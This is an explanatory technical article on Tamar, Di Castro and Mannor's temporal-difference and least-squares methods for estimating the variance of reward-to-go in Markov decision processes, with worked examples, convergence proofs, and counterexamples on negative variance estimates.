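# Temporal-difference learning of the variance of reward-to-go: the work of Aviv Tamar, Dotan Di Castro and Shie Mannor

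## The variance of a policy's total reward, and how it was computed before 2013

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions in sequence, where each action brings a reward and changes the situation for the next choice. Most of its methods evaluate a way of acting, called a policy, by the average total reward it earns. The variance of the reward-to-go measures how widely that total varies around its average when the same policy is run many times. In *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Aviv Tamar, Dotan Di Castro and Shie Mannor showed how to learn this variance from samples in problems with too many situations to list in a table. They extended the work in *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go* (2016). They built on equations from 1982 and on temporal-difference learning, a family of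 algorithms that had mostly been used to estimate averages.

### Policies, episodes and the reward-to-go

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each state, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a fixed rule, possibly random, for choosing the action in each state. Under a given policy, the process gives a reward r(x) in state x and moves to a next state x′ with probability P(x′|x). An episode is one run of the process from a starting state to a terminal state, where the reward is zero. Tamar and colleagues assume that the policy is "proper", which means that from every state the process has a positive probability of ending within n steps, where n is the number of states.

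The reward-to-go, or return, is the total collected from the starting state to the end of the episode:

B = r(x₀) + γ r(x₁) + γ² r(x₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 all rewards count equally. B is a random number, and three functions of the starting state summarise it:

J(x) = E[B | x₀ = x], the value function, or expected return

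M(x) = E[B² | x₀ = x], the second moment

V(x) = M(x) − J(x)², the variance

Suppose that one policy always earns 10, while another earns 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both have J = 10, but their second moments are 100 and 200, so their variances are 0 and 100. Someone who could not survive a result of 0 would have good reason to prefer the first policy. Such choices are common in finance, where investors rank funds by the Sharpe ratio, the expected profit divided by its standard deviation. Tamar and colleagues also name process control and clinical decision making as fields where variance matters. They point out that V is useful even to someone who cannot optimise anything, such as a client choosing among investment funds that each follow a policy designed by their own experts.

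V measures how much the total reward varies from run to run, which can differ from how much single rewards vary within a run. If rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the individual rewards have variance 1, but the undiscounted total over any even number of steps is zero.

V is the "internal" variance of the return, which would remain even if someone knew the model perfectly. In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) distinguish it from the "parametric" variance of an estimate of J, which comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate. They studied parametric variance, using the example of a mail-order firm deciding which of about 1.72 million customers should receive a catalogue. Randomness in each customer's purchases averages out over so many people, so the firm cared only about the error in its estimate of expected profit. The standard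 deviation of that estimate fell from 6.4% of the profit with 0.66 million transactions to 2.9% with 16.26 million. An investor with a single portfolio can't average out randomness in this way, and more data won't reduce the internal variance of the outcome.

### Learning the mean from samples

The value function obeys the Bellman equation, which expresses a state's value through the values of the states that may follow it:

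J(x) = r(x) + γ E[J(x′)]

For example, an undiscounted process might have one state, give a reward of 1 at each step, and end with probability 1/2 after each step. Its expected total reward J satisfies J = 1 + J/2, so J = 2. A process with n states has n such equations, and anyone who knows the transition probabilities can solve them directly when n is small.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does without the transition probabilities. After each observed step it computes the TD error,

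δ = r(x) + γ J(x′) − J(x),

and moves the estimate a small way towards the target: J(x) ← J(x) + αδ, where α is the step size. In the one-state process, suppose the current estimate is already 2. If the process continues, the target is 1 + 2 = 3 and the error is +1. If it ends, the target is 1 and the error is −1. The two cases are equally likely, so the estimate drifts neither up nor down. Starting from an estimate of 0, the errors average +1, and the estimate climbs.

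With a table, the algorithm stores one number per state, which becomes impractical as the number of states grows. If a state consists of ten quantities with ten levels each, the table needs ten billion entries, and most of those states would never be visited. Linear function approximation replaces the table with a weighted sum of a few features, J̃(x) = φ(x)ᵀw, where φ(x) is a list of numbers describing the state and w is a list of weights. The TD update becomes w ← w + αδφ(x). Each observation now changes the estimate for every state that shares the active features, so the algorithm can estimate the value of a state that no run has visited. However, the features limit how accurate J̃ can be.

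The alternative is Monte Carlo estimation, which simulates complete runs from a state and computes the mean and variance of their total rewards. It requires no equation, and it was the standard way to estimate the variance in large problems. But it needs at least two runs from a state to estimate the variance at all, and many more to estimate it reliably. In its basic form, it also needs a new set of runs for each state. To get accurate reference values for an option-pricing problem, Tamar and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each of 323 states, and the results covered only those states.

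### Sobel's recursion for the second moment

A Bellman-style equation for the variance would let a learner reuse its estimates at later states. Tamar and colleagues credit the one they use to Sobel's 1982 paper, *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Work on the subject began before that paper, and *Second order optimality in Markov decision chains* (2017) names Mandl and Jaquette alongside Sobel as its founders. Also in 1982, Benito's *Calculating the variance in Markov-processes with random reward* treated processes with finite and infinite horizons, with and without discounting.

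The derivation takes a few lines. Let B′ be the reward-to-go from the next state, so that B = r(x) + γB′. Squaring gives

B² = r(x)² + 2γ r(x) B′ + γ² B′².

Now take the average over everything that can happen after x. The reward r(x) is a fixed number. Once the process has reached x′, its past has no further influence, so B′ has mean J(x′) and second moment M(x′). Hence

M(x) = r(x)² + 2γ r(x) E[J(x′)] + γ² E[M(x′)],

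with J and M both zero at the terminal state. This has the form of a Bellman equation. M is the value function of a second process with the same transitions, in which the reward is r(x)² + 2γ r(x) E[J(x′)] and the discount factor is γ². Sobel worked with discounted processes that never end. Tamar and colleagues carried the equations over to episodes in 2013, where γ may equal 1, and the assumption of a proper policy then does the work that discounting did before: it guarantees exactly one solution.

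In the one-state process, E[J(x′)] = 2/2 = 1. The equation becomes M = 1 + 2 + M/2, so M = 6 and V = 6 − 2² = 2. The total reward is the number of steps before the end, which follows a geometric distribution with parameter 1/2. That distribution has mean 2 and variance 2, which agrees with the recursion.

A small change to the example shows why the discount must appear squared. Suppose the process gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 1/2. Again J = 1 + J/2 = 2, but now M = 1 + 2 + M/4, so M = 4 and V = 0, which is correct because nothing in the process is random. People often treat a discount factor as the probability that the process survives another step, which gives the right mean but the wrong variance. *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) proves in general that discounting the rewards gives a smaller variance than stopping the process at a random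 time with the same expected total.

### Why there is no equally simple equation for V

Subtracting J(x)² from the recursion for M cancels every term that contains the reward, and leaves

V(x) = γ² E[V(x′)] + γ² ( E[J(x′)²] − (E[J(x′)])² ).

The variance at x thus has two sources: the variance still to come after the next state, and the spread in value among the possible next states. In the one-state process the next value is 2 or 0 with equal probability, which has variance 1, so V = 1 + V/2 = 2 once more. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, prove this equation for episodes without discounting. (Their remark on the discounted case has the discount factor where V needs its square.)

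The equation is linear in V but quadratic in J, so doubling J quadruples the second term. The equations for J and M are linear in both unknowns together. The difference arises because variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between a sure 0 and a sure 20 has a mean of 10 and a second moment of 200, each the average of the values for the two options. Its variance is 100, although each option has variance zero. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also point out in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that the first two moments, unlike the variance, are linear in the probabilities of the process.

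This matters for learning from samples, because a single observed transition supplies only one value of J(x′). That value is an unbiased estimate of E[J(x′)], so the target r(x)² + 2γ r(x) J(x′) + γ² M(x′) is also unbiased for M. But the equation for V contains the square of E[J(x′)], which one value of J(x′) cannot estimate without bias.

A table avoids this difficulty because it can represent J exactly. If J is exact, then J(x) = r(x) + γE[J(x′)], and the TD error δ is γ times the difference between J(x′) and its mean. The average of δ² is therefore γ²Var[J(x′)], the second term above, and V(x) = E[δ² + γ²V(x′)]. With features, J̃ is seldom exact, and δ² then also includes the squared error of the fit.

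### Attempts from 1998 to 2012

Several groups had already tried to learn more than the mean return. *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012) reports that Dearden and colleagues derived a recursion for the second moment in 1998, for deterministic rewards, and used it in a Bayesian learning method that required numerical integration. In 2005, Engel and colleagues modelled the return as a Gaussian process, but their variance estimate combined the randomness of the transitions with uncertainty about the model, so it was not V.

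The earlier work closest to that of Tamar and colleagues was by Sato, Kimura and Kobayashi (2001), who presented a TD algorithm for the variance itself and a policy-gradient method that penalises variance in *TD Algorithm for the Variance of Return and Mean-Variance Reinforcement Learning*. In *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018), Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues recognised the 2001 algorithm as the simplest case of their own, in which a second TD learner takes δ² as its reward and γ² as its discount factor. Sato and colleagues did not use function approximation, and Tamar and colleagues saw no clear way to extend a method based on the nonlinear equation to large state spaces.

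Morimura and colleagues set out to estimate the whole distribution of the return, from which any measure of risk could be computed. They wrote a Bellman equation for the probability density of the return and fitted a Gaussian, Laplace or skewed Laplace density to it for each state and action. In the Gaussian version, the mean μ follows an ordinary TD update, and the standard deviation σ changes in proportion to δ² + γ²σ′² − σ², where σ′ belongs to the next state and action. For a deterministic policy, these updates average to zero when σ² satisfies the equation for V, so the method learns the variance as a by-product. The update rules used lookup tables. Morimura and colleagues noted that the chain rule would extend them to function approximators, but Tamar and colleagues found neither such an algorithm nor a convergence proof in the paper.

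Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor's own paper of 2012 went after policies instead of estimates. It asked for the policy with the highest mean return whose variance stays below a limit b. Mannor and Tsitsiklis had shown that problems of this kind are computationally hard even with a known model, so Tamar and colleagues settled for a local optimum. After each episode with total reward R, their algorithm updates two running estimates for the starting state,

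J̃ ← J̃ + α(R − J̃) and Ṽ ← Ṽ + α(R² − J̃² − Ṽ),

and then adjusts the policy with a much smaller step, so that the estimates have time to keep up. They proved convergence and tried the method on a simulated portfolio, in which an investor could lock money into an asset that paid a varying rate of interest and sometimes defaulted. Maximising the mean alone led to a risky policy, with higher gains than the policy under a variance limit. Maximising the Sharpe ratio led to one that almost never bought the risky asset, a result that made the authors doubt whether the Sharpe ratio was a prudent goal.

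This algorithm estimates J and V at only one state, so it cannot show where in a problem the risk lies. It also updates its estimates only after an episode ends. Tamar and colleagues closed the 2012 paper by asking whether a temporal-difference algorithm could be found for the same criteria. At the time, they knew of no method that could estimate V across a large state space using function approximation with guaranteed convergence.

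## The 2013 method: learning the mean and the second moment together

In *Temporal Difference Methods for the Variance of the Reward To Go* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2013), Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor answered the question they had raised at the end of their 2012 paper. Another version of the 2013 paper is titled *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*. Their method avoids the nonlinear equation for V by learning J and M together, each as a weighted sum of features, and then computing the variance estimate Ṽ = M̃ − J̃².

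The 2013 paper covers only episodes without discounting (γ = 1). In the 2016 article, Tamar and colleagues allow any γ above 0 and up to 1, and they add a simple regression method as an alternative to the temporal-difference algorithms. They also prove more about how to keep variance estimates from going negative, and they test the method on option pricing instead of the maze used in 2013. The formulas below include γ, and setting γ = 1 gives the 2013 versions.

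### The projected equation

For a process with n states, put J and M together in one list z of 2n numbers, with z_J as the first half and z_M as the second. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between non-terminal states, r the list of rewards, and R the diagonal matrix with the same rewards on its diagonal. The two recursions then become one mapping T:

[Tz]_J = r + γP z_J

[Tz]_M = Rr + 2γRP z_J + γ²P z_M

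The only z that T leaves unchanged is the true pair (J, M). In a large problem, z is too big to store, so the method restricts it to the form J̃ = Φ_J w_J and M̃ = Φ_M w_M. Each row of Φ_J or Φ_M lists the features of one state, and w_J and w_M are the weights to learn. J̃ and M̃ may use different features.

Applying T to such a pair usually produces functions that no choice of weights can reproduce. A projection Π therefore fits the result back onto the features, separately for J and M, by least squares. The fit counts the squared error at state x in proportion to q(x), the expected number of visits to x in one episode. The method looks for the pair that survives both steps unchanged:

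z = ΠTz

Weighting by visits is practical because averages over simulated episodes count each state as often as it occurs, so the method does not require knowing q. Other weightings can do harm, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed for ordinary TD learning of J in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. They considered an endless process and sampled its states from a distribution other than the process's long-run distribution. For every such distribution, there is a process and a set of features for which TD(0), the basic one-step algorithm, diverges.

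Tamar and colleagues make three assumptions. The policy must be proper, so that every episode eventually ends. The features must be linearly independent, since otherwise different weights could describe the same function. Every state must also have a positive chance of being visited, which one can ensure by choosing the starting states in a simulator or by dropping states that the policy never reaches.

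### Why the equation has exactly one solution

ΠT has exactly one fixed point if it is a contraction, which means that it brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor β < 1. To check this, take two candidate pairs and let z be their difference. The terms r and Rr cancel, and ΠT turns the difference into

J part: γΠ_J P z_J

M part: 2γΠ_M RP z_J + γ²Π_M P z_M

The J part does not contain z_M and is the ordinary projected Bellman operator, which earlier work had already shown to be a contraction. When γ < 1, neither averaging over next states nor fitting onto the features increases the visit-weighted size of a difference, so multiplying by γ shrinks it. When γ = 1, differences shrink only because episodes end, and a single step may not shrink their visit-weighted size. However, a theorem in Bertsekas's textbook on dynamic programming gives a norm ‖·‖_J, or measure of size, in which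 each step shrinks differences by a factor β_J < 1. The same theorem gives a norm ‖·‖_M and a factor β_M for the last term of the M part.

The remaining cross term, 2γΠ_M RP z_J, adds error to M when there is an error in J. The added error can be larger than the error in J. The one-state process from before has a reward of 1 per step, an even chance of ending after each step, and no discounting. There, a difference of 1 in J and 0 in M becomes a difference of 1/2 in J and 1 in M, so the total grows from 1 to 1.5.

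The solution is to count differences in J more heavily than differences in M:

‖z‖_α = α‖z_J‖_J + (1 − α)‖z_M‖_M

Because the number of states is finite, there is a finite constant C such that the cross term is never larger than C‖z_J‖_J. Let β̃ be the larger of β_J and γβ_M, choose ε > 0 so small that β̃ + ε < 1, and set α = C/(ε + C). Then (1 − α)C = αε, and the new size of the difference is at most

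αβ_J‖z_J‖_J + (1 − α)γβ_M‖z_M‖_M + αε‖z_J‖_J ≤ (β̃ + ε)‖z‖_α

So ΠT is a contraction with β = β̃ + ε. In the one-state process, β_J = β_M = 1/2 and C = 1, so choosing ε = 1/4 gives α = 0.8. The difference that seemed to grow now shrinks in one step from 0.8 to 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

The 2013 paper states this result slightly wrongly. In its lemma, ΠT shrinks every z, but this fails at z = 0 because the rewards make ΠT map zero to a nonzero value. The proof deals only with the linear part and is sound, and the 2016 article states the result for the difference between two points. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, extended the argument to discounted processes that never end. In that setting, one norm works for both J and M, and the factor is γ + ε.

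### How far the solution can be from the truth

Let z* be the fixed point and z_true the true pair (J, M). Tamar and colleagues prove that

‖z_true − z*‖_α ≤ 1/(1 − β) · ‖z_true − Πz_true‖_α

The right-hand side contains the fitting error, which is the error left after fitting the true J and M directly onto the features. By the triangle inequality, the distance from z_true to z* is at most the fitting error plus the distance from Πz_true to z*. Since z_true = Tz_true and z* = ΠTz*, the contraction makes the second distance at most β times the distance from z_true to z*, and rearranging gives the bound. If the features can represent J and M exactly, both the fitting error and the method's error are zero.

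When the features are imperfect, the bound is less informative than it looks. When γ = 1, its factor 1/(1 − β) has no explicit formula, because β depends on norms that the theorem only shows to exist. For ordinary TD(λ), which includes TD(0) as the case λ = 0, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give the explicit factor (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ), which equals 10 when γ = 0.9 and λ = 0. The 2013 bound is more informative in the discounted case, where the visit-weighted norm works for both functions, β̃ equals γ, and C need not exceed 2γ times the largest absolute reward.

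The bound has a second weakness, which concerns M. A large C pushes α towards 1, so that errors in M hardly count in the norm. Dividing the bound by 1 − α shows what it implies for M alone:

‖M − M̃‖_M ≤ 1/(1 − β) · [ (C/ε)‖J − Π_J J‖_J + ‖M − Π_M M‖_M ]

Even with the best choice of ε, the bound multiplies the fitting error in J by 4C/(1 − β̃)². Suppose the one-state process ended with probability 1/100 at each step instead of 1/2. Then J = 100, M = 19,900, C = 1.98 and β̃ = 0.99, and the factor is 79,200. If the features of a larger problem with these constants missed J by 1, or 1%, the bound would allow an error in M about four times as large as M itself. Bounding the error in J first and then the error in M removes the 4 but still leaves a factor of 19,800. For long episodes, the bound therefore hardly limits the error in M. It limits the error in V even less, since V = M − J² is only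 9,900 here.

### LSTD: estimating the equations and solving them

The fixed point involves 2n numbers, but the learner needs only the weights. A least-squares fit leaves an error that is orthogonal to the features, and writing this condition out for both functions gives two small systems of linear equations:

A w_J = b, with A = Φ_Jᵀ Q(I − γP)Φ_J and b = Φ_Jᵀ Q r

C w_M = d, with C = Φ_Mᵀ Q(I − γ²P)Φ_M and d = Φ_Mᵀ QR(r + 2γPΦ_J w_J)

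Here Q is the diagonal matrix of expected visits, and C is a matrix unrelated to the constant C in the proof. With 50 features for each function, there are 50 equations for w_J and 50 for w_M, regardless of the number of states. The equations for w_M depend on the solution for w_J through d.

Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) estimates these matrices from data and solves the equations. It already existed for J. Boyan (2002), in *Technical Update*, describes two drawbacks of ordinary TD learning that motivate it: TD may use data inefficiently, and the user has to tune the step sizes by hand. Tamar and colleagues simulate N episodes, add up the following quantities over the steps of each episode, and average the sums over episodes:

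A_N: φ_J(x)(φ_J(x) − γφ_J(x′))ᵀ

b_N: φ_J(x) r(x)

C_N: φ_M(x)(φ_M(x) − γ²φ_M(x′))ᵀ

d_N: φ_M(x) r(x)(r(x) + 2γφ_J(x′)ᵀŵ_J)

They solve A_N ŵ_J = b_N first, put ŵ_J into d_N, and then solve C_N ŵ_M = d_N.

As N grows, the estimated weights converge to those of the fixed point with probability 1. The proof uses little more than the law of large numbers. The expected number of visits to x in an episode is q(x), and the expected number of moves from x to x′ is q(x)P(x′|x), so the expected sums are A, b, C and d. Separate episodes are independent, so the averages converge to these values. The contraction result and the independence of the features ensure that A and C are invertible, so the solutions converge too.

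### TD(0): adjusting the weights after each episode

The online algorithm keeps only the two lists of weights. It computes two TD errors for each step of an episode:

δ_J = r(x) + γJ̃(x′) − J̃(x)

δ_M = r(x)² + 2γ r(x)J̃(x′) + γ²M̃(x′) − M̃(x)

δ_J is the usual TD error, and δ_M is the TD error for the modified process that has M as its value function. The reward in that process depends on J(x′), which the learner doesn't know, so it uses its current estimate J̃(x′). When the episode ends, it updates both sets of weights with the same step size ξ:

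w_J ← w_J + ξ Σ φ_J(x)δ_J

w_M ← w_M + ξ Σ φ_M(x)δ_M

The sums run over the steps of the episode, and all the errors in them use the weights from before the update. So although the algorithm learns from single transitions, this form of it updates the weights only after the episode ends. Tamar and colleagues mention the possibility of updating after every transition but do not pursue it. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh do this for discounted processes.

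The one-state process illustrates the updates. Its single feature is 1, so J̃ = w_J and M̃ = w_M. Both weights start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and each of the two episodes visits the state twice.

| Episode | δ_J at the two visits | w_J after | δ_M at the two visits | w_M after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1, 0.8 | 0.38 | 1.4, 0.8 | 0.42 |

In the second episode, the first visit leads back to the same state. Its error for M is 1 + 2 × 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4, where the 2 × 0.2 comes from the new estimate of J. The second visit leads to the end, so its error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The variance estimate is now 0.42 − 0.38² ≈ 0.28, still far from the true value of 2.

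An episode in this process lasts two visits on average, and an episode of that length happens to produce the average update. On average, w_J moves towards 2 and w_M moves towards 2 + 2w_J, which rises to 6 as w_J approaches 2. After 20 two-visit episodes, w_J is 1.76 and w_M is 4.19, so the estimate of J has reached 88% of its true value, but the estimate of V only 55%.

This one-way dependence is also the core of the convergence proof. Stack the weights into one list w. The average update then has the form ξ(Gw + g), where g is a fixed list and G is the matrix

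G = [ −A, 0 ; 2γΦ_Mᵀ QRPΦ_J, −C ]

The upper-right block of G is zero because the update of w_J does not use w_M. G is therefore block triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of its diagonal blocks, −A and −C. These all have negative real parts, so the differential equation dw/dt = Gw + g converges from any starting point to the one point where A w_J = b and C w_M = d. Random episodes add noise with mean zero, but a standard theorem on stochastic approximation shows that w still converges to this point with probability 1. The theorem requires step sizes whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum, such as ξ = 1/k for episode k. The first condition lets the weights move any distance, and the second makes the effect of the noise die out.

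The cross term in the lower left of G has no effect on the eigenvalues, however large the rewards are, so one schedule of step sizes suffices for both sets of weights. Tamar and colleagues contrast this with actor-critic algorithms, which evaluate a policy while changing it. In those algorithms each part depends on the other, and the proofs need one to learn much faster. But the theorem concerns only the limit, and the cross term does matter after a finite number of updates. Without a regularisation term, the analysis in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Sangadi, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2024) requires a step size that depends on eigenvalues that are usually unknown.

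### Looking further ahead, and direct regression

Both algorithms so far compare a state only with its immediate successor. LSTD(λ) also compares it with states further ahead. It replaces one application of the Bellman operator with a weighted average of one, two, three and more applications, where l + 1 applications have weight (1 − λ)λˡ. Tamar and colleagues first solve the multistep equation for J, then use the result as a fixed part of the reward in the multistep equation for M. Since the two equations no longer share one mapping, the proof does not need the α-weighted norm. For 0 < λ < 1, each operator is a contraction in the visit-weighted norm, even when γ = 1.

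To estimate the multistep matrices, the learner keeps a fading sum of recent features, called an eligibility trace. At each step, the trace for J is multiplied by γλ and the trace for M by γ²λ. A larger λ makes the solution depend less on estimates at later states and more on observed rewards. For ordinary TD learning with γ = 0.9, raising λ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the error factor of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy from 10 to 1.9. But they note that learning is often faster in experiments with λ below 1.

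In the regression method of 2016, Tamar and colleagues record, for every visit to a state, the total reward collected from then until the end of the episode. They use least squares to fit J̃ to these totals and M̃ to their squares, without using estimates at later states. With enough data, the method converges to Πz_true, the direct fit on the right-hand side of the error bound.

That might seem to make regression the better method, but the answer depends on the problem. Take a single episode with two steps, a reward of 1 at each, and again a constant feature of 1. LSTD gives J̃ = 2, M̃ = 6 and Ṽ = 2. Regression has the totals 2 and 1 to work with, and gives J̃ = 1.5, M̃ = 2.5 and Ṽ = 0.25. If the data come from the one-state process, LSTD is exactly right after one episode. It saw one step that continued and one that ended, and from these it has in effect inferred an even chance of ending.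 (An episode of a different length would have misled it.)

The same episode could instead come from a process with two states, in which the first always leads to the second and the second always ends the episode. The total reward from the start is then always 2, and the true variance is zero in both states. Because the constant feature is the same in both states, LSTD still treats them as one state with an even chance of ending. Its variance estimate is 2 however many episodes are used, while the regression estimate stays at 0.25.

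## Negative variance estimates and the experiments of 2013 and 2016

The TD and regression methods both estimate the variance as Ṽ = M̃ − J̃², and this subtraction can turn small errors into large ones. Suppose J = 100 and V = 25, so M = 10,025. If M̃ is 1% too low and J̃ is exact, the variance estimate is about −75. If M̃ is exact and J̃ is 1% too high, the estimate is −176. In general, the subtraction multiplies a relative error in M by M/V = 1 + J²/V, which is 401 here. When a return is the sum of n roughly independent rewards whose mean is not zero, J and V both grow in proportion to n, and so does J²/V, which makes the variance hardest to estimate this way in long episodes.

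Variance cannot be negative, so a negative estimate must be wrong, but an equally large overestimate cannot be detected this way.

### A chain with negative estimates in its last two states

Tamar and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2013 on a chain of 30 states, and repeated the example in 2016. Every step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The process moves one state towards the end with probability 0.7 and one state back with probability 0.3, except that in the first state it stays put instead of moving back. The features for J are a constant and the position, and those for M also include the square of the position. Tamar and colleagues solved the LSTD(λ) equations exactly, with λ = 0.95, so there was no sampling noise, but the variance estimate was still negative in the last two states.

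The true values help to explain why. From the last state, the episode lasts another 2.5 steps on average, with a variance of 13.1, so M is only 19.4, compared with about 5,700 in the first state. Apart from the weighting by visits, a least-squares fit penalizes an error of 14 in M equally in both states. That error is about 0.25% of M in the first state, but more than the whole variance in the last.

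Variance estimates can also go negative during learning, even when a table could represent J and M exactly. Sherstan and colleagues ran the TD updates on a chain of four states with random rewards, starting all estimates at zero. With step sizes of 0.01 for J and 0.001 for M, M̃ lagged behind J̃², and the variance estimate fell well below zero before it recovered.

### Do shared features prevent negative estimates?

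In 2016, Tamar and colleagues proposed avoiding negative estimates by choosing suitable features. According to their Proposition 14, Ṽ is non-negative in every state if J and M use the same features and those features can represent a constant function. The proposition applies to a direct fit of the true J and M onto the features, which the regression method approaches as data accumulate.

The proof writes each fitted value as a weighted sum of the true values:

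J̃(x) = Σ ωₓ(i) J(i) and M̃(x) = Σ ωₓ(i) M(i)

The weights ωₓ(i) are the same in both sums because the features are the same. They add up to 1 because the fit reproduces a constant function exactly. Jensen's inequality says that the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, so

J̃(x)² ≤ Σ ωₓ(i) J(i)² ≤ Σ ωₓ(i) M(i) = M̃(x)

Both inequalities require the weights to be non-negative. The proposition does not assume this, and for many common features it is false.

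A chain of three states is enough for a counterexample. The process starts in state 3, moves to 2, then 1, and then ends, with a reward of 1 at each step and no discounting. Nothing is random, so J(x) = x, M(x) = x² and V(x) = 0. If J and M share the features 1 and x, J can be represented exactly, but M̃ has to be a straight line.

| State x | J | M | M̃, direct fit | Ṽ, direct fit | M̃, TD fixed point | Ṽ, TD fixed point |
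|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 14/3 | 2/3 | 14/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 26/3 | −1/3 | 9 | 0 |

The direct fit is negative in two of the three states. The fitted value in state 1 is a weighted sum of the three true values, with weights 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6. The last weight is negative because a higher value in state 3 tilts the fitted line and lowers it at state 1. The weighted average of J² is then 5/6 + 4/3 − 9/6 = 2/3, which is less than J̃² = 1, so the Jensen step fails.

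Tamar and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether a similar choice of features could prevent negative variance estimates at the TD fixed point. The last two columns show that a shared feature set that includes a constant does not. In those columns M̃ is the line (13/3)x − 4, which can be checked by substituting it into the projected equation.

The article by Tamar and colleagues seems to have no published correction. The journal's page for it shows none. Tamar's web page, *Publications*, links to a discussion of an error in a different paper, from 2015, but has no such note for this one.

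### Where the guarantee does hold

The proposition is true for non-overlapping tiles, which divide the states into groups and give every state in a group the same value. The fitted value for a tile is the average over its states, weighted by visits, so no weight is negative.

The proof works for no other kind of feature. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, fitting averages the values. Fitting a second time must change nothing, which is possible only if the averages run over separate groups of states. For any other features, some process gives a negative estimate. For example, suppose the fit at x puts a negative weight, −c, on state i, and every episode lasts one step, with a reward of 1 in state i and 0 elsewhere. Then J̃(x) and M̃(x) both equal −c, and Ṽ(x) = −c − c².

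Tamar and colleagues also list CMACs among the safe features, but a CMAC adds up the values of several overlapping tilings, which can produce negative weights. For example, in a 2 × 2 grid of equally visited states, with one tiling for the rows and another for the columns, the fit at any corner puts a weight of 3/4 on that corner, 1/4 on each adjacent corner and −1/4 on the opposite corner.

With non-overlapping tiles, the TD fixed point also can't give a negative variance when λ = 0. For each tile, the projected equations set J̃ and M̃ to the averages of r + γJ̃(x′) and r² + 2γrJ̃(x′) + γ²M̃(x′) over the visits to that tile. These are the exact equations for a smaller process whose states are the tiles. On entering a tile, this process draws one of the tile's states in proportion to visits, collects its reward and moves to the tile of the next state. J̃ and M̃ are the true moments of the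 return in that process, so Ṽ = M̃ − J̃² is a true variance. The same holds for LSTD with a limited number of episodes, with observed frequencies in place of probabilities. Ṽ can still be far from the variance in the original process.

This protection disappears when λ > 0. Suppose that an episode starts in state a or state b₂ with equal probability. State a gives a reward of 1 and leads to b₁, which gives 2 and ends the episode. State b₂ gives 0 and ends it. One tile contains a, and the other contains b₁ and b₂. The return from a is always 3, so V(a) = 0. The second tile has J̃ = 1 and M̃ = 2 for every λ, while

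J̃(a) = 2 + λ, M̃(a) = 5 + 2λ, Ṽ(a) = 1 − 2λ − λ²

The estimate is 1 with λ = 0 and −1.61 with λ = 0.9. As λ rises, J̃(a) moves towards its true value of 3, because the multistep equation gives more weight to the reward of 2 that actually follows. But the equation for M contains the cross term 2γrJ̃(x′), where J̃(x′) remains 1, the average for the tile, at every λ. M̃(a) is therefore 7 at λ = 1, although its true value is 9.

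### Constraints and clipping

The other remedy dates from 2013 and works with any features for which the constraints below have a solution. It requires M̃ to be at least J̃² in a chosen list of states:

φ_M(x)ᵀw_M ≥ (φ_J(x)ᵀw_J)²

LSTD finds w_J first, so the right-hand side is a known number and the condition is linear in w_M. The constrained method then looks for weights whose M̃ is the best fit to its own Bellman update among all weights that satisfy the conditions. It finds them by repeating the step

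w ← Π_H[w − ηΞ⁻¹(Cw − d)]

Here C and d come from the LSTD equations, η is a small step size, and Ξ is any symmetric positive definite matrix. Π_H moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies all the conditions, with distance measured by Ξ. If the ordinary LSTD solution already satisfies them, the iteration converges to that solution.

Tamar and colleagues derive convergence from a 2011 theorem by Bertsekas. When η is small enough, the distance to the solution shrinks at least geometrically. The theorem requires the Bellman update for M to be a contraction in the visit-weighted norm, which holds for γ < 1. For γ = 1, they use the multistep equation with λ > 0. There must also be a choice of weights that satisfies every condition strictly, and having one feature that is positive in all states guarantees this. The 2016 article adds a proof that the method still converges when C, d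 and w_J come from simulation.

On the 30-state chain, the constraints removed the negative estimates, and the plots show little change in accuracy elsewhere. However, the method does not guarantee nonnegative estimates for states outside the list, and each projection takes more computation with a longer list.

Tamar and colleagues also say that they cannot quantify how the constraints affect the error, and that it is easy to construct examples where the error increases. It increases in the three-state chain. If the constraints cover all three states, the solution for λ = 0 becomes M̃ = 1, 16/3, 29/3, and the variance estimates become 0, 4/3 and 2/3. The sum of their squared errors rises from 8/9 to 20/9, because correcting state 1 raises the whole line and makes the estimates in the other two states worse.

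A simpler option is to replace negative estimates with zero. In the same example, this gives 0, 2/3 and 0, and the sum of squared errors falls to 4/9. Doing so never increases the error in any state, because the true variance is at least zero. Tamar and colleagues call this a "trivial remedy" that loses information in the states concerned. The objection is fair, because a variance of zero implies that the outcome is certain. But the constrained method also returns zero wherever one of its conditions is binding, as in state 1 of the example.

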